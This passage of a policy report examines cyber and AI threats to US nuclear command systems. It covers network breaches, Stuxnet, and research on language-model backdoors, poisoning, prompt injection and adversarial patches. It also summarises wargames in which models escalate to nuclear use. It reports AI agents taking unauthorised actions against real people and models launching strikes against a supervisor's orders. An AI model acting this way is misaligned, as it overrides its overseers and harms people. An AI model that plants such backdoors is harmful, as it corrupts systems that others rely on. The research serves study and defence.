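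In January 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) opened an audit of how effectively the department had reduced cyber risks to "high-risk" NC3 systems. No findings appear to be public, and they may stay secret. The same office's *Evaluation of DoD’s Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), which concerns command after a nuclear attack, is entirely classified, and the office has not released a redacted version.

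Public test reports have similar gaps. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), in December 2024 the Air Force completed two mock cyberattacks on its KC-46A tanker, which supports nuclear operations among other missions, but the public summary does not give the results. For the new helicopter that will protect the missile bases, DOT&E planned to put its cyber findings in a classified report. Secrecy is reasonable because a list of unfixed weaknesses would help an attacker, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the results were good.

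Fewer people now do this work. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to reduce its staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". DOT&E staff told GAO that the armed services might use the rapid-development route to avoid some tests. NNSA has lost 11.9 percent of its federal employees since early in the 2025 fiscal year, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*. That review did not examine cybersecurity, so it can't show whether the losses made the agency easier to attack.

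### Two breaches at the nuclear weapons agency

In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. The update carried the company's genuine digital signature, so customers who installed updates promptly, which is normally good practice, were at risk. About 18,000 customers installed it, and the hackers picked a much smaller number to exploit further. That December, Politico reported that the hackers had entered networks at the Energy Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration. The department said the code had reached only business networks and had not affected national security functions. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

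In July 2025 hackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and Bloomberg reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was among the victims. Bloomberg's source knew of no sensitive or classified information being taken. The Energy Department said the attack had reached very few of its systems because the department mainly used Microsoft's cloud service, which did not have the flaw. Microsoft blamed Chinese groups for the wider campaign.

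That October, the trade publication CSO reported that intruders had also used SharePoint flaws to enter computer systems at the Kansas City plant, which makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American warheads. Its sources disagreed about whether the intruders were Chinese or Russian. No public evidence shows that they reached the production machinery.

None of these reports describes access to a warhead or to nuclear command. But business networks hold information that an intelligence service wants, such as staff lists and purchasing records. Someone who knows which company supplies a component, and who signs for it, can more easily tamper with the next delivery. Officials also gave their assurances before investigators had finished.

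### Cloud One and the CIA, November 2026

The US Air Force runs scores of applications on Cloud One, a platform that combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet. Hackers have broken into it, according to The Straits Times' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), a Reuters story based on accounts from five unnamed people. Two of them said that staff had discovered the intrusion while upgrading the system, in the month or so before the story was published.

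One source said the intruders had exploited a software flaw to reach the control plane, the layer from which administrators manage everything on the platform. From there, they could in theory have checked which aircraft were ready to fly or where spare parts were going. Reuters could not establish whether they had done so, who they were or whether they had stolen anything.

Associated Press' *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026) gives a more reassuring account, in which the breach did not affect any mission-critical or classified system. Both accounts could be accurate, because an intruder can reach a control plane without using the applications under it, and officials decide for themselves which systems count as mission-critical. Investigators would need reliable logs to settle the matter, but an intruder with administrator privileges may be able to alter them.

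One application on Cloud One combines air-defence radar data and other feeds from across North America. Air defence watches for aircraft and cruise missiles. It is separate from the satellite and radar system that warns of ballistic missiles, though NORAD is responsible for both. No published account reports that the intruders accessed the radar data. In a crisis, however, officers who found such a breach might not know whether the intruder was looking for the radar data or the spare-parts lists, the kind of doubt that Acton describes.

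The response to the breach also cut off some administrators' access and prevented users from updating applications already on the platform. Users therefore could not apply fixes at a time when companies across the industry were disclosing serious new software flaws. In 2023 the platform's managers had boasted of a "100% success rate" against attackers, but they could only have counted the attacks they had noticed.

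A few days before the Cloud One story, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates American intelligence agencies, confirmed a breach of a system they share. Analysts use the system to search public and commercial data, according to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026). Officials at both agencies said no classified system was affected. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) cites a source who said no other systems were currently at risk, and *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agencies had resolved the disruption. According to the Associated Press' *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says* (2026), it was unclear who was responsible or exactly what information they had obtained.

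The material in such a system is public, but analysts' searches are not. An intruder who could read those searches might learn what worried the CIA, and one who could plant documents might mislead the agency. No report suggests that either happened. The possibility matters for nuclear warning because, as Blair described, NORAD weighs intelligence about an enemy's intentions alongside satellite and radar data.

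### Sabotage of nuclear and missile programmes

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, is the best-documented cyberattack on a nuclear programme. It targeted the equipment that controlled centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. The code changed the speed of the centrifuges so that they wore out or broke. An earlier version interfered with their valves and replayed readings recorded during normal operation, so the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

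The evidence is much better for what the code did than for how much it achieved:

| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The code targeted Natanz | Several specialists took it apart independently, and its settings matched the plant's layout | Strong |
| It broke about 1,000 centrifuges | International inspectors' records show that Iran removed about that many around the start of 2010 | Moderate, since centrifuges also failed for other reasons |
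| The United States and Israel made it | Detailed journalism based on unnamed officials, without formal confirmation from either government | Fairly strong |
| It delayed Iran's programme substantially | Competing estimates, while Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising | Weak |

The recorded readings worked at Natanz because the operators relied on the system the code had corrupted. The same trick would have been harder in June 1980 because the Strategic Air Command also received data directly from the sensors, so an intruder would have had to falsify two sets of data consistently. The Natanz attackers also reportedly rehearsed on real centrifuges of the same type. A working copy of another country's nuclear command system would be much harder to obtain, as Acton's doubts about untested cyberattacks suggest.

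The evidence for American sabotage of North Korean missiles is weaker. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2017 that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the missile programme in 2014. They pointed to the Musudan, a medium-range missile that failed in 88 percent of its tests, while the Soviet missile it was based on had failed in 13 percent. They acknowledged that the failures could have other causes.

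Seven of eight Musudan tests in 2016 failed. If each test had a 13 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least seven failures would be about 4 in a million. But North Korean engineers had altered an old Soviet design and tested it hastily. If their version failed 70 percent of the time without sabotage, the chance would be about 26 percent. The test record therefore doesn't show whether sabotage or poor engineering caused the failures. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on North Korean missiles, argued in 2017 that engineering problems were the better explanation, since other North Korean missiles were flying successfully. That year the country tested missiles that used a different engine and could reach the United States.

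North Korea's leaders also read the newspaper reports of sabotage against their missiles. Whether or not the sabotage worked, these reports could persuade them that the missiles might fail when needed, which would weaken crisis stability.

### Isolated and old systems

Officials often argue that the most sensitive systems are safe because an air gap separates them from the internet. In GAO's 2026 survey, some programmes gave the lack of a network connection as a reason for having no plan for "zero trust", an approach in which every user and device must prove its identity even inside the network. Only four of the 24 Pentagon business programmes in GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) lacked such a plan, while most weapon programmes were not implementing one.

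An air gap stops many attacks because a hacker abroad can't log in, but people still have to move data across it. In 2008 someone at a base in the Middle East put an infected flash drive into a military laptop, and the malicious code spread to classified American networks. William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, revealed the case in 2010 and called it the most significant breach of US military computers to date. The computers at Natanz also had no internet connection, and Stuxnet probably reached them on removable drives or contractors' equipment.

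Maintenance can also expose systems to intrusion. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems that held unclassified data. American "digital escorts" entered the commands for them, but some escorts lacked the expertise to recognise a harmful one. Microsoft ended the practice within days of the report. There is no public evidence that any of the engineers abused the arrangement.

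Warning and communication systems can't be fully isolated, because they have to receive radio signals. DOT&E reported that relatively simple attacks carried by radio caused critical disruptions to military missions in tests during the 2023 fiscal year. The public report does not identify any of the targets as a nuclear system.

Command posts also depend on building controls for power and cooling. ExecutiveGov reports that such equipment is increasingly interconnected and remotely operated, and that attackers may reach it through poorly secured links. In October 2026 Nextgov reported that officials suspected Iran in a series of cyberattacks on freezers at American military bases. A cooling failure in a computer room would be more serious, because it could shut down equipment that the attackers had not broken into. CISA (the American civilian cybersecurity agency) and several other departments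 published a guide in April 2026 to applying zero trust to this kind of equipment (CISA, 2026).

The argument that older equipment is harder to hack is better supported for some parts of the nuclear system than for others. Until 2019, the network that carries launch orders to missile crews used eight-inch floppy disks from the 1970s. "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address," an Air Force officer responsible for it told the trade publication C4ISRNET that year. NNSA officials told GAO that current warheads contain little vulnerable computing equipment because of their age, according to HSToday. This was NNSA's own preliminary finding, and it covers the weapons, not the networks that command them.

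Bruce Blair described two weaknesses in US nuclear command systems in The New York Times in 2017. He wrote that in the 1990s the Pentagon found an electronic back door into a radio network that sent launch orders to submarines, and that the Navy had crews confirm such orders in another way. He also wrote that a review after the loss of contact with 50 missiles in Wyoming in 2010 found the missiles vulnerable to a cyberattack that could have disabled them. The reviews are not public. If Blair was right, equipment from before the internet had weaknesses that its operators did not know about for years.

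Old equipment also breaks, and spare parts and people who understand it become scarce. The United States has operated the Minuteman III for more than 50 years, though the Air Force designed it to last ten, according to GAO. A 2017 review of Air Force NC3 found that the service understood the short-term needs of its 62 component systems but had more work to do on the long-term ones, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

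Any protection that old technology provides is temporary. The Pentagon is replacing 1980s technology in NC3 with digital systems, The Cipher Brief notes, and warheads that enter service after 2030 may contain more computers. Designers can build in protections that the old equipment lacked, but for years old and new parts will have to work together through connections that did not exist when engineers designed the old ones. TWZ's *Navy’s New ‘Doomsday Plane’ Delayed* reports delays to the new aircraft for relaying orders to submarines, which could prolong that period.

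An attack can disrupt a system without touching its most protected part, as happened to a commercial satellite service run by the American company Viasat. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers entered the ground network that managed the service and disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems, including some that the Ukrainian military used. The satellite was undamaged. The attack also cut the remote link to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, although nothing suggests that the attackers intended this. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia.

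A similar attack on a satellite network that carried both conventional and nuclear messages could accidentally cut nuclear links. Shabbir (2026), in *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*, raises the related concern that mixing nuclear command with other space systems endangers those systems. Mixing also has an advantage, because an enemy must disable more satellites to silence a force that can send orders over many networks.

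### Dependence on suppliers

About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon with goods and services, and many keep sensitive military information on their own computers, according to GAO (2026). If one in a thousand were breached each year, that would be 200 breaches. The department now requires its suppliers to meet cybersecurity standards, but GAO recommended that it first assess outside factors that could undermine the programme.

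A trusted supplier can also cause damage without any attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Backup machines that ran the same software could fail along with the main ones, which is another example of a common-cause failure.

AI suppliers raise a further problem, because a company that trains a model also shapes what it will refuse to do. In 2026 this became the subject of a court case between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of the Maven system used in the Iran campaign. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

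On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

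The government's concern has a technical basis. A supplier can change a model's behaviour through further training or an update, and can also withdraw the service if the model runs on the supplier's computers. The model might then refuse a task or become unavailable to a command that had built its crisis planning around it. But nearly every software company can alter its products, and the SolarWinds attack shows that an intruder can do so without the company's knowledge. Unlike a hidden saboteur, a supplier that announces its limits in advance also gives the military time to look for an alternative. The ruling shows how one court viewed the designation, and is not evidence that Anthropic ever altered a model to harm the military.

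The Pentagon could reduce its dependence on the supplier by keeping a fixed copy of a model on its own isolated computers. The supplier could then neither change the model nor switch it off. But military staff would have to find and fix the model's faults themselves, or carry each of the supplier's updates across the air gap.

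## Laboratory experiments on attacking machine-learning systems, and on attacking with them

Even a fixed copy of a model on an isolated network may contain a flaw that someone planted during training, and the model still responds to whatever data the military feeds it. Researchers have published many experiments on these weaknesses, using commercial, academic or freely available models.

An attacker can mislead a model at three points. In data poisoning, the attacker adds crafted examples to the training data so that the model learns a rule the attacker chose. After training, an attacker can alter the live input to create an adversarial example. For instance, a printed pattern stuck on a truck can stop an image detector from detecting the truck. Many language models also look up documents or run other programs before they answer, which gives an attacker a third point of entry. A false document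 can put a false claim into the answer, and instructions hidden in a document can change what the model does next, which is called prompt injection.

### Poisoned training data

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that attackers need roughly the same number of poisoned documents for a large language model as for a small one, even though larger models are trained on more text. Earlier researchers measured poison as a share of the training text, so they expected attackers to need far more of it for a large model. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. A model with this backdoor writes normally until the phrase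 appears in a prompt, then produces gibberish.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Poisoning 0.1 percent of that text, a share that earlier work had assumed, would have taken about 155,000 documents.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

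Any officer would notice gibberish, though losing a tool at a moment the enemy chose could still matter. A backdoor that made a model play down one kind of warning would be worse, but the experiments did not test anything so specific. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training survives the safety training that follows. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

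In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can also help pass a hidden behaviour from one model to another. They told a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy fine-tuned on them still answered ordinary questions in English. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

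| Effect of the trigger | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B answers in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B writes as if in the 19th century | 600 | 20,000 | 8% | 72% |
| A small image classifier misreads digits | 500 | 9,000 | 10% | 61% |

With a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b, the German rate rose from 0 to 98.7 percent. The researchers also tested a harmful trait by training models on examples in which a model cheats on its tasks under a special instruction. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful answers 6.7 percent of the time under that instruction, about as often as one without this training. When clean examples replaced four-fifths of the set, the rate rose to 15.7 percent.

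Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model tends to link German to the task of writing numbers because that task and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned lists. It therefore answers in English when asked for a story. The clean lists have the same task without the German, so only the name distinguishes the poisoned lists.

An auditor who tested a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, and diluting the batch with trusted data of the same kind might activate the backdoor. But the attack needs much more poisoned data than the gibberish attack, since about 5 percent of the examples in the German mixture were poisoned. The number lists also work only if the attacker and the victim start from the same model, although the 19th-century experiment did not have this limitation.

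### Altered images and radar echoes

In many published attacks on image detectors, researchers edit the image file. To do that to a military satellite image, an enemy would first have to break into the system. A physical attack needs no break-in because it changes the object itself, but the pattern added to the object must still fool the detector despite the effects of printing, weather, distance and the camera.

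*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested patterns designed to fool a detector that finds cars from above. In edited images, patterns placed around a car reduced the detector's confidence by 85.5 percent on average, compared with 21 percent for random patterns. The researchers then printed their patterns and filmed three cars from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. The printed patterns around a car reduced confidence by 25 to 57 percent. A printed pattern on the roof, which had been less effective in the edited images, reduced it by 25 to 80 percent, depending on the car and the light.

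Other physical tests gave conflicting results. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, put printed decals on two model cars and photographed them from distances that imitated a drone's view. None of 21 attempts within the intended range fooled the detector, compared with 12.1 percent in simulation. If the true physical rate were also 12.1 percent, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7 percent of the time, so the test can't show that the decals work less well in reality than in simulation. By contrast, *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defensive training for aerial detectors, found a physical pattern nearly as effective as its digital version.

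Shrestha and colleagues also tested a plain, unoptimised decal of the same size. It accounted for half to nine-tenths of the attack's apparent success against detectors, so studies without this comparison may exaggerate the danger. In their simulations of a related task, outlining vehicles in an image, the attack's success rate fell from 69 percent at heights of 19 to 30 metres to under 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres. Imaging satellites fly hundreds of kilometres up, but they have far better optics.

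Woo and Lee assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector. *ColorFD* (2026) did not use the detector's internal details, yet in edited images it matched or beat attacks that did. The method still relies on querying a detector many times to see which changes work.

*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports a 92.59 percent success rate in physical tests of cold patches meant to hide pedestrians from infrared cameras. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulated metal reflectors placed around a vehicle and fooled a radar recognition model 69.1 percent of the time. Nobody built the reflectors for that test, and the simulated attacker knew the model.

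These experiments are more relevant to the search for mobile missile launchers than to launch warning. A patch can't cover a rocket plume, which warning satellites in high orbit watch from about 36,000 kilometres away. Hiding a launcher from an enemy's image software might make a crisis less dangerous, because the launcher's owner would have less reason to fear a disarming strike. Decoys that the software mistook for launchers would be more dangerous than hidden launchers if they made a force appear to be preparing for war.

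### Errors in unfamiliar conditions

A model can fail just as badly without an attacker if conditions differ from those in its training data. Users often rely on the model's confidence score to catch such failures. If the score is well calibrated, predictions made with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that scores often lose this calibration when conditions change.

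In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested how simulated cloud and sensor noise affected 16 image models, about half of them trained on satellite or aerial pictures. The models classified scenes such as farmland or housing with an average accuracy of 84 percent on clear images, 34 percent under medium cloud, 15 percent under the heaviest cloud and 8 percent under sensor noise.

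A human analyst would also fail to identify farmland under solid cloud, but would know that the picture showed only cloud. Almost all the models remained too confident, and those trained on satellite or aerial images were more overconfident than those trained on everyday photographs. Referring the least confident predictions to a person did not help much, because the models were highly confident in many of their wrong answers. Two standard corrections did not solve the problem. A third correction roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

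Changed conditions may also produce one kind of error more than the other. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from earlier tests that road-scene detectors err mainly by missing objects when conditions change. Engineers had set the detectors' thresholds on data similar to the training set, which does not guarantee any particular miss rate in fog or in another country.

Like missile-warning engineers, radar researchers who work on recognising military vehicles often have to rely on simulations. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) trained recognition models entirely on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types, then tested them on real measurements. Accuracy was 81 percent with one simulator and 86 percent with another, although both used the same vehicle designs. Combining the simulators raised accuracy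 to 88 percent. The paper also cites an earlier method whose accuracy fell from almost 95 percent on an easier test to 66 percent under slightly less favourable conditions.

An invented example shows how a detector trained on simulated launches could fail. The software judges a track only by the brightness of the plume. In the simulations, missiles average 10 on a brightness scale and clutter averages 6, both following bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of missiles and clutter in the training data, the confidence that a track of brightness x is a missile is:

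confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(x − 8)))

The software refers a track to an officer unless it is at least 90 percent confident either way. An adversary then introduces a missile with a dimmer plume, averaging 7.

| What the software does | Simulated missiles | New, dimmer missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a missile | 93% | 6% |
| Refers the track to an officer | 7% | 27% |
| Dismisses the track as clutter | 0.5% | 67% |

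Further tests on the original simulations would keep giving the reassuring results in the middle column. The referral rule would catch only about a quarter of the new missiles, because the software rates the average one 98 percent likely to be clutter. A radar could still detect them later in flight if it did not depend on the same software.

The Space Force's filter for satellite tracks has an advantage over this imaginary detector, because Northrop Grumman trained it on real data. But John Stengel, who directs the company's work in this area, told C4ISRNET that engineers would have to add other countries' new weapons to the training scenarios. He also said the software would show the operator even a track that did not look like a real missile. That would be safer than removing such tracks from the screen, which is what the Space Force's account of the trial implied the software did.

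### False documents and images

Intelligence staff increasingly use software to search news, social media and commercial satellite images, and anyone can publish material for it to find. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues added false texts to a collection of millions of texts that a language model consulted. With five false texts per question, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90 percent of the time. The researchers knew the questions in advance. An attacker would find it harder to learn an intelligence agency's questions unless someone had leaked or stolen its analysts' searches.

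Estimates of how often chatbots repeat disinformation from the open web vary widely. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in 33 percent of its tests. A study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* that August found disinformation in only 5 percent of answers from four chatbots. Its researchers thought chatbots cited the network mainly on obscure topics with little reliable coverage. In the early hours of a crisis, an unfamiliar base or a sudden troop movement could be such a topic.

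Fabricated images can also influence people directly. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and American share prices dipped briefly before officials denied the report. Traders can react within seconds and lose only money, so the episode is weak evidence of how intelligence officers would behave. No public experiment appears to have measured how often fabricated satellite images change a professional analyst's judgement about an attack.

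False information could also hide a real attack. The War on the Rocks article *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes how an enemy might persuade American warning officers that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite. Officers who considered a surprise attack very unlikely might welcome the harmless explanation. The article presents no measurements to support this argument.

### AI as a codebreaker

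AI can also find weaknesses in the systems that protect military data. A digital signature shows that a message or software update came from its stated sender and that nobody has changed it. Future quantum computers could break most signature schemes now in use, so the American standards agency NIST has been considering replacements. One candidate was HAWK, designed by an international team that included researchers at Leiden University and a Dutch research centre (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026).

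Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much better attack on HAWK, a cryptographic scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it. The supervising researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped organise the work.

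The attack exploits a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, or from about 585 years to less than five minutes at a billion steps a second. Larger keys remain impractical to break, but they would need to be twice as long to give the promised security, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme a day after Anthropic published it, according to The Hacker News (2026).

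Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery exposed no one's messages, and it does not apply to NIST's other candidates. The same project made an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster, but the full cipher remains secure. A government that found a comparable flaw in a cipher already in use might keep it secret and gain the kind of hidden advantage that Gartzke and Lindsay consider dangerous.

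### Hacking and patching

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the longest hacking tasks that AI models can complete at least 80 percent of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, and that the best models are starting to become too capable for the tests to measure.

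Real intrusions require many steps, so AISI also builds simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete such an attack, after Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Success in these tests is good evidence that a model can link the steps of an attack, but weaker evidence that it could do so on a network whose defenders are watching for intruders.

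Control over such agents is another problem. AISI found that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of one test. A state that sent a similar agent into an enemy's conventional networks could not be sure the agent would stay out of nuclear ones.

Automated patching has also improved. In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. The organisers inserted 63 flaws, of which the entrants found 54 and repaired 43. The entrants also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. Today's models are much stronger, but software owners still have to install the repairs.

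Defenders can find flaws first in new software, because they can search the code before release. HAWK, for example, was withdrawn before deployment. Attackers have the advantage with software already in service, because they need only one flaw that works, while the owner has to confirm each report, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and install it everywhere. Anthropic notes that people already struggle to check and fix the bugs that models find.

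Repairs are likely to lag furthest in old military systems. Technicians may have few chances to take a warning system out of service, and a changed program may need new tests before anyone certifies it for nuclear use. If people discover 12 flaws a year in a system and each takes six months to repair, about 6 are open at any time. If AI raises that to 120 a year and repairs still take six months, about 60 are open. To get back to 6, the owner would have to repair each flaw in about 18 days.

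That calculation assumes that outsiders can find the flaws. An AI tool can't search code that its user doesn't have, and some old command equipment runs on software that was never sold or published. The newer digital parts of nuclear command share more components with civilian products, so they probably give attackers more to study.

### What an attacker on nuclear command would need

None of these experiments used a real NC3 system. The researchers started with several things that a foreign government would have to steal, build or do without.

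| What the laboratory supplied | What an attacker on NC3 would need |
|---|---|
| The model, or as many queries as the researchers wanted | A copy of secret software, or long access without detection |
| Control of the training data | A way to plant data that passes military checks and survives later training |
| Objects close to the camera, with one sensor to fool | Control over how a missile appears to distant satellites, and a matching deception for radar |
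| Questions known in advance | Knowledge of what analysts will ask in a crisis |
| A test network with a route to the target | A way across the air gap and through later barriers |
| Repeated attempts with immediate results | Success on the first serious attempt, perhaps without a rehearsal |
| No staff comparing the output with other evidence | A deception that survives calls between command posts and direct data from the sensors |

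An insider or a supplier would already meet some of these requirements, and an attack on the commercial data or conventional intelligence tools that inform nuclear decisions would involve fewer of them. Unfamiliar situations, such as a new missile or unusual sky conditions, can cause errors without any attacker in the network.

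## Simulated crises: how language models and human users behave

A planted flaw or a false track in a nuclear command system can start a war only if someone acts on it. Researchers can't experiment on real nuclear crises, so they simulate them. Some have put language models in charge of invented countries or asked the models for advice. Others have had teams of people manage a crisis using a command system that an enemy might hack, or measured how readily individuals follow bad advice from a machine.

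### The first games between language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated 14 days of relations among eight invented countries. In each run, one language model played all eight countries. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The team ran the simulation ten times for each combination of five models and three starting situations.

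In the simulations, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.2 percent of their actions. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm, did so in about 7 percent. Its output once included the reason "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 became steadily more aggressive even when nothing hostile had happened before the game, though the prompts still gave the countries conflicting goals and described some as wanting to change the world order.

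Each action counted toward an escalation score: −2 for a peaceful step, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. Thirty peaceful steps would cancel out one nuclear strike. The total can mislead because it also depends on how many actions a model takes. In the scenario that started peacefully, GPT-4-Base launched about 20 nuclear strikes per run and GPT-3.5 about one. GPT-3.5 still had a slightly higher average score, 20.9 against 19.1, because it took twice as many actions.

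Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the game with a small model, Mistral 7B, to see how easily a user could reduce escalation. They first lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, from 1 to nearly 0. This cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Telling the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut the score by 57 percent, and nuclear strikes fell from about six in ten runs to none. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 percent.

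Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But they did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals, so some of the calmer decisions may have been worse. If adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 can halve the score, other words could also raise it, including instructions that an enemy hides in a document.

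Later models did not clearly behave better. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 models newer than those Rivera tested. Some of the models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

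In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

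In 95 percent of the games, at least one side made a move ranked at or above a tactical nuclear strike, meaning a limited strike on a military target. Two of the higher-ranked moves are threats, so slightly fewer games may have included an actual nuclear explosion. The models never chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Their mildest move, returning their forces to their starting positions, accounted for 7 percent of choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

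GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it lost all four matches against other models and reached the level of a tactical strike in only one of its six games. With a deadline, it won six of eight matches and reached that level in every one. If deadlines made no difference, a split in wins at least this lopsided would occur about 3 percent of the time. But the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. In one, the enemy planned to overthrow the government, and in another it was about to launch a nuclear attack. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate these effects.

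The rules also rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat to destroy cities gained much less until either side had used a nuclear weapon. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. One prompt, given to both leaders, included the warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". A model that made concessions under these rules would have helped its opponent win, so the lack of concessions is weak evidence of how the same model would advise a government that wanted to avoid a war.

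Payne built accidents into the game to imitate technical failures and unauthorised actions. Each nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning into a move one to three steps higher, and the opponent did not know the escalation was accidental. If a side makes ten such moves at a 10 percent risk each, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games.

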